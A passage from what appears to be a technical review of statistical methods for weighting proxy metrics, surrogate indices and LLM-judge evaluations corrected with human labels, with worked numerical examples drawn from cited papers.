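*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) extends the three-measure approach to categories, such as whether a document contains an accusation. (Gold-standard labels are those that a study treats as the truth.) Three models each label a document yes or no, which makes eight possible patterns and therefore seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns, which are the share of documents whose true label is yes and, for each model, how often it labels a document yes when the truth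 is yes and when the truth is no. The frequencies determine the unknowns once the researcher specifies one model that labels documents yes more often when the truth is yes than when it is no.

The method then replaces each label with a number that is right on average. For a model with a correct-yes rate t and a false-yes rate f, the number is (label − f) / (t − f), counting yes as 1 and no as 0. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a yes becomes 1.14 and a no becomes −0.29. These numbers average 1 over the true yeses and 0 over the true noes. Combining the numbers from three or more models makes the result less sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated rates.

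Older versions of this approach required the models' errors to be independent once the true label was known. Egami and Shin require this only among documents with similar observed features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical summary of the text. This allows models to make the same mistakes on difficult documents, as long as those features capture the difficulty.

They tested the method on simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements, with errors that met this condition. Treating the majority vote of three labels as the truth gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the right answer in only 1.8% of runs, while the method's intervals contained it in 94.8%. Even with 15 labels, majority voting reached 53.8%.

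A test of the new method used 1,412 real complaints to Chinese officials, where the models' errors were not guaranteed to be independent. It estimated how accusations of wrongdoing affected whether officials reported a complaint to their superiors. The coefficient was −1.04 with expert labels and ranged from −1.87 to −0.39 with each of the three models' labels alone. The new method gave −0.84 without any expert labels. Over repeated resampling, its 95% intervals contained the expert figure 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a method that used 500 expert labels. Two of the three models were from the GPT family, so shared errors may explain some of the shortfall.

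With four or more labels, there are more frequencies than unknowns, so the model's fit can be checked. A poor fit shows that errors are dependent, though a good fit doesn't prove that they are independent. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and treating related models as one measure. They also suggest adding human labels, even less accurate ones, because people may make different mistakes. If independence is in serious doubt, they recommend collecting some expert labels, which can be used to test the assumption and correct the result.

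### Why an accurate correction can rank proxies worse

Measures can also share errors because they use the same sample. If the customers who see a new feature happen to be big spenders, both their engagement and their profitability will look better, whatever the feature does. An assistant that happens to write unusually good patches during an evaluation will do well with both the tests and the reviewers. The observed covariance between the proxy and the valid measure is therefore the covariance of the true effects plus the covariance of the sampling errors. Several technology companies have developed estimators that subtract the sampling error covariance.

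Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, tests whether this helps a company choose a proxy. The data cover 262 experiments on a consumer platform and 69 candidate proxies for profit. Only about 10% of the variance in measured profit effects came from real differences between experiments. Provenzano ranked the proxies on half of the experiments and compared each ranking with the profit gained by following each proxy in the other half. Within each experiment, the decision and the profit came from different customers, so noise common to both could not inflate the result. The table gives the average rank correlation over 67 random splits and the share of pairs each method ordered correctly in a simulation based on the same data.

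| Ranking method | Held-out correlation | Pairs correct in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the sampling errors alone | 0.305 | 79% |
| Slope corrected only for the proxy's own noise | 0.286 | 85% |
| Plain correlation, uncorrected | 0.249 | 82% |
| Slope with the shared error removed | 0.211 | 73% |
| Rescaled covariance with the shared error removed | 0.124 | 64% |

An example from the paper shows how an exact correction can make a ranking less reliable. The true effects of proxy A have a covariance of 1.0 with the target's, and those of proxy B have a covariance of 0.8, so A is better. Sampling error adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, because A is also more closely related to the target across individual customers. The observed gap is therefore 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and subtracting the shared error reduces it to the true gap of 0.2. The correction leaves the uncertainty from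 having few experiments unchanged. If the gap has a standard error of 0.5 before and after the correction, the uncorrected ranking is right about 95% of the time and the corrected one about 66%. Matching the uncorrected ranking's accuracy after the correction would take sixteen times as many experiments.

This depends on the shared error being larger for better proxies. It was on this platform, where ranking the proxies by the correlation in their shared error gave much the same order as a separate estimate of their quality (rank correlation 0.65). When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated world, the plain correlation got 60% of pairs right, down from 82%, and did worse than most of the corrected methods. It would do even worse with clickbait. A misleading headline raises clicks and lowers purchases, but people who click more may also buy more, so the shared error would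 make clicks look like a good proxy.

The evidence comes from one platform, and none of the differences from the plain correlation on held-out data is individually statistically significant. A few experiments dominate the data, so for a typical proxy the 262 experiments provide only about as much information as ten. The stronger evidence is that the differences between methods in the real data closely tracked those in the simulations, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

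The study also does not show that shared error belongs in an estimate of how closely a proxy tracks the target. In the simulation, the plain correlation was too low by about 0.19 on average, which matters little for a ranking but would distort the weights in a blend. A full statistical model of both kinds of covariance removed almost all of this bias, but its typical error was 0.26, compared with 0.22 for the plain correlation. The measure of profit was so noisy that even 262 experiments were too few to estimate precisely the correlation used in a weighting formula.

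## The best weights when no one responds to them

A company that has estimated these quantities can calculate weights for its decisions. The blend in the coding example minimized the error in one assistant's score. A company that tests many changes cares more about the total improvement in the target from the changes it releases, and the best weights for that purpose are somewhat different. Chou derives them for A/B tests, in which a company gives a random group of users a new version of its product and compares them with another group kept on the old version. The derivation assumes that the weights don't affect each measure's errors, which holds when nobody designs the changes to score well on the blend.

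### From a launch rule to weights

Each change has a true effect P on the proxy and a true effect Y on the north star. Chou assumes that across changes the two effects are jointly normal, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. An experiment with n users in each group estimates both effects, with sampling errors whose covariance matrix is 2Ω/n. Ω is the covariance matrix of the two metrics among individual users, and the factor of 2 is there because each estimate is the difference between two group averages, which both have sampling error.

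The company calculates the blend aP̂ + (1 − a)Ŷ, where the hats mark estimates, and launches the change if the blend is more than z standard errors above zero. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z is 1.645. A change is worth Y if the company launches it and nothing otherwise, so the expected gain from an experiment is

[cov(blend, Y) / sd(blend)] × φ(z√q).

Here sd(blend) is the blend's standard deviation across experiments, q is the share of its variance that comes from sampling error, and φ is the standard normal density. The first factor is large when the blend tracks the north star. The second factor shrinks as the noise grows, because a noisy blend rarely exceeds the threshold.

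The best weights have no exact formula in general, but Chou shows that in large enough experiments they are very nearly proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) · 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ,

where Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effect with Y. Dividing the results by their sum makes the weights add up to one.

This is a penalized regression of the target on the measures. If the company knew the true effects, regressing Y on them would give weights Σ⁻¹Γ, and since Y, the north star, is itself one of the measures, it would get all the weight. Regressing Y on the noisy estimates adds 2Ω/n to Σ, which penalizes a metric whose noise is large compared with the variation in its true effects. The factor 1 + z², the 3.7 mentioned earlier, increases this penalty because the company acts only on extreme results. As n grows, the penalty disappears and the weight moves to the north star.

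A company choosing between two versions with no default needs no threshold, so z is zero. The formula then reduces to the earlier one, which gives the coding assistant's 25 reviews a weight of 50%. If the company keeps the current version unless the new one is significantly better at the 5% level, the weight on reviews falls to about 21%, as though the company had only 7 reviews.

### A worked case

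Chou's simulations use numbers that are easy to check by hand. True effects have a variance of 1 on the proxy and 0.01 on the north star, with a covariance of 0.08, so they correlate 0.8. Among individual users the two metrics have variances of 25 and 16 and a covariance of 8. If k stands for (1 + z²) · 2/n, which is 7.41/n, the matrix to invert is

[ 1 + 25k    0.08 + 8k ]
[ 0.08 + 8k  0.01 + 16k ]

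and multiplying its inverse by Γ = (0.08, 0.01) gives weights on the proxy and the north star in the ratio

1.2k : (0.0036 − 0.39k).

With 10,000 users per group, k is 0.00074 and the ratio is 0.00089 to 0.00331, so the proxy gets 21% of the weight. The table also gives the expected gain from each rule as a share of what the company would gain if it knew every true effect.

| Users per group | Weight on proxy | Gain, proxy alone | Gain, north star alone | Gain, blend |
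|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 73% | 17% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 79% | 63% | 84% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 80% | 77% | 87% |

Solving for the exact weights gives 96%, 22% and 12%, and the gains hardly change. The proxy alone can't gain more than 80%, which is its correlation with the north star, however large the experiment. The north star alone gains more than the proxy once each group has more than about 23,000 users. A company that switched from the proxy to the north star at that size would gain about 80% there, compared with 88% for the blend.

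The weights apply to metrics in their original units, so they don't directly show how much each metric influences the blend. True effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the north star, so with 10,000 users per group, a 21% weight on the proxy moves the blend almost three times as much as the 79% weight on the north star. The two metrics have equal influence only at about 25,000 users per group.

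A good proxy also changes how large experiments should be. If a company has ten equally promising ideas and judges them by the blend, it gains nearly nine times as much from ten experiments with 1,000 users per group as from one with 10,000. If it uses the north star alone, it gains less than three times as much. Chou concludes that companies with good proxies should run more and smaller experiments than companies with poor ones.

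### Why the proxy's false positives rise with sample size

A company that relies on the proxy alone will launch more useless changes as its experiments grow, even though larger experiments usually make decisions safer. In the worked case, changes with no effect on the north star still have true effects on the proxy, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A small experiment misses many of these effects, but a very large one detects nearly all of them. Half are positive, so the company launches almost half of the useless changes. The share is 28% with 1,000 users per group, 42% with 10,000 and 45% with 20,000. A significance test on the proxy controls the risk of mistaking noise for an effect on the proxy, but not the risk of launching a change that does nothing for the north star.

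A larger experiment may not help the proxy detect good changes either. Suppose a change improves the north star by one standard deviation. Chou calculates that if the two metrics' true effects correlate below about 0.64, the proxy has less than an 80% chance of detecting the change, however large the experiment is.

Testing the north star alone keeps the false positive rate at 5%. With the blend, the rate is 28%, 27% and 21% at the three experiment sizes, and it approaches 5% only in much larger experiments. The rate is this high at the optimal weights because launching a change with no effect on the north star does no harm in this model. A company that has to maintain every feature it launches should put more weight on the north star than the formula does, or subtract a cost for each launch before optimizing.

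Without such costs, the significance test is hard to justify. At 10,000 users per group, using the weights for z = 0 and launching every change with a positive blend would gain 91% instead of 84%.

### Clicks and plays at Netflix

Chou applies the method to 15 A/B tests at Netflix, with 50 treatment arms (versions compared with the existing product). The north star is plays and the proxy is clicks, which come before plays but are less closely connected to long-term engagement. The spread of estimated effects was about 12 times their typical standard error for clicks and 2 times for plays, so clicks were about six times as sensitive. About 60% of arms had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays.

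At the median size of about 5 million users per arm, the best blend puts 52% of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million users, all the weight goes to clicks, and at 25 million, about 90% goes to plays. By the model's estimates, the blend gains more than using plays alone at every size in the data, and more than using clicks alone wherever plays get any weight.

Even at 25 million users, clicks alone would gain more than plays alone, although plays have 90% of the weight. Both are possible because a small weight on a metric with large effects can matter a great deal. The worked case has the same pattern at 20,000 users, where the proxy has 11% of the weight and still does slightly better alone.

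Shared sampling error could have made clicks look like a better proxy than they were. Chou checked for this by splitting each experiment's users in two and comparing the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on plays in the other. The slope was close to the one from the unsplit data. The gains are calculated from the fitted model, so they depend on its assumptions and on covariances estimated from only 15 tests.

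### Portfolios and Pareto fronts

Often a company has several proxies and no useful reading of the north star when it has to decide. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *estimated* effect and the *true* effect on the north star:

quality = corr(P, Y) / √(1 + noise variance / var(P)).

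In a small experiment, the denominator matters most, so a precise proxy is best. As the experiment grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the best-aligned proxy becomes the better choice.

Choosing weights to maximize the quality of a combination is the same problem as choosing a portfolio with the highest ratio of return to risk. Each proxy is an asset, its covariance with the north star is its return, and its variance, including noise, contributes to the risk. Two proxies that move together add little diversification, so they don't both get large weights. If all the weights are positive, the solution is Chou's formula with z = 0 and the north star's own estimate left out.

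Tripuraneni and colleagues tested this on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, fitting the weights on three-quarters of the tests and evaluating them on the rest. They scored each proxy by counting the significant results that matched the north star's direction, subtracting those that contradicted it, and dividing by the number of tests in which the north star was significant. Their combination of three proxies scored 0.67. Weights chosen to maximize this score directly, and held fixed for experiments of every size, scored 0.61. The combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy, but 0.30 is still weak. If effects are normal with mean zero, a proxy of that quality has the same sign as the north star's true effect in only about 60% of experiments, though many of the errors will involve tiny effects.

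*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves et al., 2025) keeps precision and alignment as separate goals. Among 70 metrics in about 300 experiments, those that detected effects most often tended to correlate least with the long-term target metric, daily active users. The method searches for the *Pareto front*, the set of weighted combinations of metrics that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other. The company then picks one of these combinations.

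Over the next six months, Zito and colleagues tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 new experiments. It reached significance 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy detected the movement 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, and in other analyses it did so less than 1% of the time.

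A Pareto front is useful when a company can't agree on how much a missed improvement matters compared with a mistaken launch, but it leaves that choice open. Chou's formula makes the choice by valuing every launch at its effect on the north star, and it lets the tradeoff vary with the size of the experiment. Zito and colleagues advise first checking whether a larger or better-designed experiment could measure the north star directly.

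### When the target arrives too late

A blend can't include a measurement that doesn't exist yet. If the coding company cares whether customers renew after a year, a two-week experiment ends too early to measure that. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines short-term measures into a prediction of the later outcome. The method needs an experiment that records the short-term measures and a second dataset, usually historical, that records both those measures and the outcome.

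The analyst uses the historical data to predict the outcome from the short-term measures and from characteristics that the treatment can't affect, such as age, then calculates this prediction, the *surrogate index*, for everyone in the experiment and compares its average between the treated and untreated groups. With a linear prediction, the estimated long-term effect is the sum of the short-term effects, each multiplied by its regression coefficient, so the coefficients act as the weights in a blend of proxies.

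Three conditions must hold for the result to equal the true long-term effect. First, the experiment must assign the treatment at random, or at random among people with the same observed characteristics. Second, historical and experimental subjects with the same short-term measures and characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes, a condition called *comparability*. Third, once the short-term measures and characteristics are known, the treatment must carry no further information about the outcome.

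The last of these is the *Prentice condition*, from Ross Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Prentice wanted a surrogate to give a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome, and called the resulting condition "rather restrictive". In the simplest case, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and no hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

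Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job-training program with nine years of follow-up data. In Riverside, the program raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid Riverside's later outcomes and fitted the index on 13,725 people from three other locations. With six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Averaging the employment effect over those six quarters gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect later faded. An index built on only one quarter gave 1.1 points.

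The abstract reports that using six quarters also cut the standard error by 35%. A prediction can be more precise than the outcome itself because it leaves out the variation that the short-term measures can't explain. But if the Prentice condition fails, it also leaves out part of the treatment's effect, and the standard error doesn't reflect this omission. The condition failed in the training data when the index used three quarters or fewer, because being in the program still predicted later employment after accounting for the short-term measures. A company can run this check only on an old experiment for which it has the long-term outcome.

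### The surrogate paradox

The main objection to relying on surrogates is that a treatment can improve the surrogate and harm the target, even though the two are positively related. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case. Regulators approved a drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

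The coding assistant could produce the same *surrogate paradox*. Suppose that customers are 0.5 percentage points more likely to renew for each additional patch they accept per week. Accepting the patch causes only 0.2 points of this, and the rest arises because keen programmers both accept more patches and renew more often. A new version writes more persuasive explanations, so customers accept two more patches a week, but it also introduces bugs that they discover months later and that lower renewals by 0.6 points. The surrogate index predicts a gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1 point, but the real effect is 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2 points.

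This example has two faults, a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate and a hidden common cause. Measuring more short-term outcomes, such as bug reports, can capture more of the direct effect but may not reduce the bias from the common cause. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that even if a treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones, a common cause can make the surrogate index overestimate long-term effects and sometimes get their sign wrong. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another way to estimate long-term effects when such causes are unobserved.

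The paradox can also occur when a treatment improves the surrogate for some people and harms the target for others. In all these cases, a correlation among individuals is poor evidence of how changing the surrogate would affect the target. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes this point about cancer trials, where a measure may predict which patients survive even though a treatment's effect on that measure doesn't predict the treatment's effect on survival. Chou's Σ describes how effects vary together across experiments, which is closer to the evidence a company needs.

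Effects across experiments can also be used to calculate the risk that a change that improves the proxy harms the north star. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues calculate this probability from the observed proxy effect, using the joint normal distribution of effects. In an example with 20,000 users per group, a proxy effect of 0.08 is just statistically significant, but the change still has a 46% chance of harming the north star. The chance is 9% at an effect of 1, which is typical for the proxy, and falls below 5% at about 1.2. A company using a proxy alone should therefore require a minimum effect as well as statistical significance.

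Technology companies report that reversals are rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a prevalent concern. The exceptions were cases such as pricing, aggressive monetization of games and changes to how a platform ranks content quality. When Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Participants also noted that there is little public evidence on how effects change over time. Companies tend to stop experiments with obviously bad results early, so harmful changes are underrepresented in long-term data.

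*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days in 200 Netflix A/B tests with 1,098 arms. The prediction and the actual average led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, mostly because neither showed a significant effect. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the prediction, 79% were significantly positive over 63 days, and none were significantly negative. Launching on the prediction would have caught 65% of all the changes that were significantly positive over 63 days. These results concern one metric over two months, so they are weak evidence about a proxy that measures something different from the target.

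### Which assumptions matter most

The assumption that effects are normally distributed seems to matter least. Zhang and colleagues found that effects at Netflix had fatter tails than a normal distribution, so very large effects were more common. Chou repeated the simulations with a heavy-tailed distribution, and the blend still gained more than either metric alone.

Moderate errors in the covariances also reduce the gain only slightly. Suppose the company in the worked case believes the correlation is 0.8 and so puts a 21% weight on the proxy at 10,000 users, but the correlation is really 0.6. It gains 72% of what perfect knowledge would bring, compared with 74% for the best weights, 63% for the north star alone and 59% for the proxy alone. The gain changes slowly with the weights near the optimum, so a rough estimate is usually good enough.

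A proxy that has stopped working does much more harm. If the correlation has fallen to zero, the same weights gain only 32%, half as much as the north star alone. All of these methods assume that a new experiment resembles past ones. The workshop participants generally agreed that surrogates work well only within one class of experiment, so weights learned from notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. Sigerson and colleagues also describe how a team could break a past relationship by exploiting it. If activity on day 7 used to predict activity on day 60, a team could raise day 7 activity by sending notifications every seven days. Zito and colleagues refit their weights every five to six months, and check them by withholding from one group of users all the changes launched on the proxy's evidence.

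The last assumption is that no weight is negative. In the worked case, the unrestricted formula gives the north star a negative weight below about 800 users per group. In an experiment that small, the north star's estimate is mostly noise that it shares with the proxy, so subtracting a little of it cancels some of the proxy's noise. Chou drops any metric with a negative weight and recalculates, so clicks get all the weight in small Netflix experiments. The restriction makes the score slightly less precise but ensures that it never falls when the north star's estimate rises. For a metric where less is better, such as complaints, the company reverses the sign before fitting.

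Companies may also prefer simpler weights than the formula gives. The workshop participants distrusted surrogates whose movements they couldn't explain, and often found it hard to improve on the short-term version of the target itself. But when that version is too noisy or doesn't yet exist, the choice of proxies can matter a lot. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares rules for targeting customers by their revenue over 18 months. A rule fitted to a surrogate index detectably outperformed the existing policy, while a rule fitted directly to revenue from the first one to six months did not.

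## How many expensive labels an evaluation should buy

The weights in the previous section rely on how the proxy behaved in past experiments, so they do a lot of damage if the proxy has since stopped working. A company that can afford some human labels can avoid this risk by measuring the proxy's bias on the system it is evaluating. It then has to decide how many labels to buy.

### Correcting a judge with a random sample

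Suppose a judge grades 2,000 of the coding assistant's patches and accepts 70%. Maintainers review 200 of these, chosen at random, and accept 52%, while the judge accepted 72% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 20 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 20 = 50%.

The calculation can also start from the human labels. The maintainers accepted 52%, but the judge's scores suggest that their sample was 2 points better than the full set, so the estimate is 52 − 2 = 50%. Statisticians call a score used this way a *control variate*. It must correlate with the human labels and have a known average over the full set, but it can have any amount of bias. *Prediction-powered inference* is a recent name for the method when the control variate is a model's prediction.

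The corrected estimate is right on average whatever the judge's bias, as long as people label a random sample. A blend keeps part of that bias in exchange for less noise. But to use the correction, the company has to pay to measure the judge's bias on each new system, even if that bias has hardly varied in the past.

### The cheapest mix of labels and judge scores

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of items that people should label. The judge scores every item at a price c_g, and a person labels each item with probability p at a price c_h. Write H for the human label and MSE for the average squared difference between the judge's score and H. After T items, the expected cost is T(c_h·p + c_g) and the variance of the estimate is

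[Var(H) − MSE + MSE/p] / T.

The last term grows as p falls, because each labeled item then has to represent more unlabeled ones. Multiplying cost by variance cancels T, so the cheapest way to reach any given precision is to choose the p that minimizes

(c_h·p + c_g) × (Var(H) − MSE + MSE/p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = √[ (c_g/c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) ].

This applies while the MSE is below c_h/(c_h + c_g) times the variance of the human labels. Above that threshold, the company should have humans label everything and stop using the judge.

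Suppose a judge label costs 1% as much as a human label, and people accept half of the patches, so Var(H) = 0.25. The company wants a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which would take 400 human labels without a judge. Costs in the table are expressed as the equivalent number of human labels.

| Judge's squared error | Share labeled | Patches judged | Human labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
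| 0.05 | 5% | 1,920 | 96 | 115 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 2,200 | 180 | 202 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 1,680 | 336 | 353 |
| Above 0.2475 | 100% | None | 400 | 400 |

If the judge only accepts or rejects, its squared error is the fraction of the time it disagrees with people. A judge that agrees with them 90% of the time halves the cost, but one that agrees 80% of the time saves only 12%, and one that agrees 75% of the time isn't worth using even at 1% of the price of a human label.

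The company can save more by calibrating the judge, which means replacing each verdict's 1 or 0 with the share of patches that people accept after that verdict. For the 80% judge, these shares are 0.8 and 0.2 if its two kinds of mistake are equally common. The squared error then falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and the saving rises from 12% to 26%. The 75% judge now saves 16%. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate their cheap rater in a similar way before applying the rule. Calibration also removes any average offset, such as the 20 points in the first example, which would otherwise add to the squared error.

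The judge's price matters less than its accuracy. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives typical prices of $0.01 for a judge's score and $0.20 for a human review. When a judge's score costs 5% as much as a human review, as it does here, a judge with a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.10 saves 35% of the human-only cost, compared with 50% when it costs 1% as much. A free judge with the same error would save 60%, because the total can't fall below the human-only cost multiplied by MSE/Var(H), which is 0.40 in this case.

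### Labeling where the judge is least reliable

Labeling every kind of patch at the same rate wastes money on the kinds that the judge nearly always grades correctly. In *active* labeling, the probability of buying a label depends on the item. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that item, with a maximum of 1. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each correction by the probability of buying its label.

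Suppose the judge's squared error is 0.02 on short patches and 0.18 on long ones, and the company has equal numbers of each, so the average is still 0.10. The best plan is to label 3.7% of the short patches and 11% of the long ones, which reduces the cost from 50% to 41% of the human-only cost. But if the company misjudges which patches are difficult and swaps these rates, the cost rises to 90%, because the few labels on long patches then have very large weights and each disagreement moves the estimate a lot. A judge that is confident when it is wrong causes the same problem.

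In the main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a collection of paired chatbot answers. The cheap rater was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the expensive one was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash. To reach a typical error of 5 points, active labeling needed about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. On only the comparisons where Gemma was most or least certain, active labeling needed about 50%.

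Those results show how well a cheap model can replace a more expensive model, not a person. Two of the other datasets had human ratings of whether a source document supported an answer or a summary. On the answers, active labeling was only slightly better than labeling a fixed share at random. On the summaries, the cheap rater was so weak that both methods saved little, even when the active method used the rater's true errors.

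To apply the rule, the company also needs to know the judge's error and the variance of the labels before it has bought any. Angelopoulos and colleagues either took these quantities from comparisons of other models or labeled all of the first 200 items. In the example with a standard error of 2.5 points, the best plan uses 180 labels in total, so starting with 200 would exceed it. For a standard error of 1 point, the best plan uses about 1,120 labels, so an initial 200 matters much less, especially since those labels also count toward the final estimate.

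Later tests of active methods have had mixed results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports up to 28% less squared error than uniform sampling with 70 labels. The method in *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) chooses each item from all those still unlabeled and updates its predictions as labels arrive. Across eight datasets, it nearly always beat an older active method that considers items in a fixed order, but in some settings the extra adaptivity made its estimates less efficient than those from simpler methods. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found no rule that was best on every dataset, and uniform sampling was competitive. Labeling a random share of items is therefore a sensible default until the company has good evidence about where its judge makes mistakes.

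### Why judge scores alone cannot pick the best system

A company that only wants to know which of several assistants is best may still need human labels. A bias common to all the assistants doesn't affect their ranking, but Ao and colleagues prove that if the judge's bias can differ between them in any way, every procedure that uses only the judge's scores will, in some situation, choose wrongly at least half the time.

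The proof compares two situations that produce identical scores. Suppose the judge gives assistant A an average of 80 and assistant B an average of 75. The judge may be right about both, in which case A is better, or it may overrate A by 10 points, in which case B is better. Because the scores are the same, any procedure chooses A with the same probability p in both cases. It is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p when A is better and p when B is better. At least one of these error rates is one half or more, no matter how many of the judge's scores are collected.

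*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a case in which a judge model ranks other models in exactly the reverse order. The judge grades them on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and every model is right whenever the judge is right. The models therefore disagree with the judge only when it is wrong, so better models have more correct answers marked as mistakes. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B's answers served as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They were 79% accurate but badly scrambled the ranking of the top ten models.

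The impossibility result depends on having no information about the bias. If the judge's bias has varied between similar assistants with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 10-point lead is strong evidence, because it is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two assistants' biases. The company still needs some labels on new assistants to check that they resemble the old ones.

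Human labels can also mislead if the company chooses them selectively and then takes a simple average. Suppose the judge accepts half of the patches, and people would accept 90% of those and 30% of the rest, or 60% overall. If people review 10% of the patches the judge accepted and 50% of those it rejected, they will accept only 40% of the patches they review. More reviews chosen in the same way won't change this. Weighting each review by the inverse of its selection probability restores the 60%, but only if every kind of patch has some chance of review. Ao and colleagues therefore set a minimum selection probability, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also recommends continued human sampling even when the judge is very accurate.

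Comparing systems can take far fewer labels than measuring each one. Ao and colleagues used four combinations of model and prompt to classify the intent of 385 banking queries. All four gave the same answer on 338 queries, so labeling those couldn't change the comparison. To find a combination within 1 percentage point of the best, at 95% confidence, uniform sampling needed 222 labels on average. Sampling only the 47 disputed queries needed 28, and choosing adaptively among them reduced this to 24. The method worked so well partly because one correct label is enough to grade all four answers, whereas a maintainer has to review each coding assistant's patch separately.

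When each review grades only one output, a strict guarantee can require a lot of data. In one of the paper's simulations with four systems, none of the 1,000 runs had enough evidence to stop after 2,000 rounds. In an earlier version of the paper, a similar method did better on support tickets, choosing the best model in all 40 trials and cutting the cost of human audits by about 90%.

### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

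Even a free judge can save only a limited number of labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores on randomly chosen items, no unbiased method can use the judge to make one label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. This limit is 1.33 labels at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9.

Noisy human labels lower this limit, because no judge can predict the noise. In the earlier example, the tests correlated 0.8 with the target but only 0.4 with a single review, so with prediction-powered inference they would save at most 16% of the reviews. Even a perfect measure of the target would correlate only 0.5 with a single review, so it would save 25%.

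The main result of Dorner and colleagues concerns new models that may be better than any available judge. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

An example shows why such an accurate judge helps so little. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is also right about 90% of the answers. In a favorable case, the judge flags every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones, so it flags 20% of the answers, and half of those are wrong. People no longer need to check the other 80%, but the flagged answers still contribute a variance of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the judge, the variance was only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each label used with the judge is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels used alone.

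A judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor predictor of how many human labels it will save. A judge that accepted every answer from this model would also agree with people 90% of the time, but it would save no labels. *The RAT* (2026) describes a milder case, in which GPT-4o-mini supplemented 200 human labels in an evaluation of systems that look up documents before answering. The judge accepted so many bad outputs that even large numbers of its labels couldn't replace a modest number of human ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true score. Its advantage is greatest when the true score is near 50%, where human labels vary most.

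In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the largest possible saving in expensive labels on MMLU was usually well below a factor of two, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark with expert preferences, the saving with GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two for models about as good as the judge or better.

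Later work hasn't overturned this limit, though some achieves larger savings under different conditions. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes, one label could be worth up to eight. This may happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialized judge.

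Results from earlier models can also substitute for a better judge. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use them to predict which benchmark questions a new model will answer correctly, then choose informative questions and correct the predictions with the model's actual results. With data on more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions, they matched the precision of uniform sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions. This also saves labels if people have to grade the answers, but it requires a fixed benchmark with results from many earlier models.

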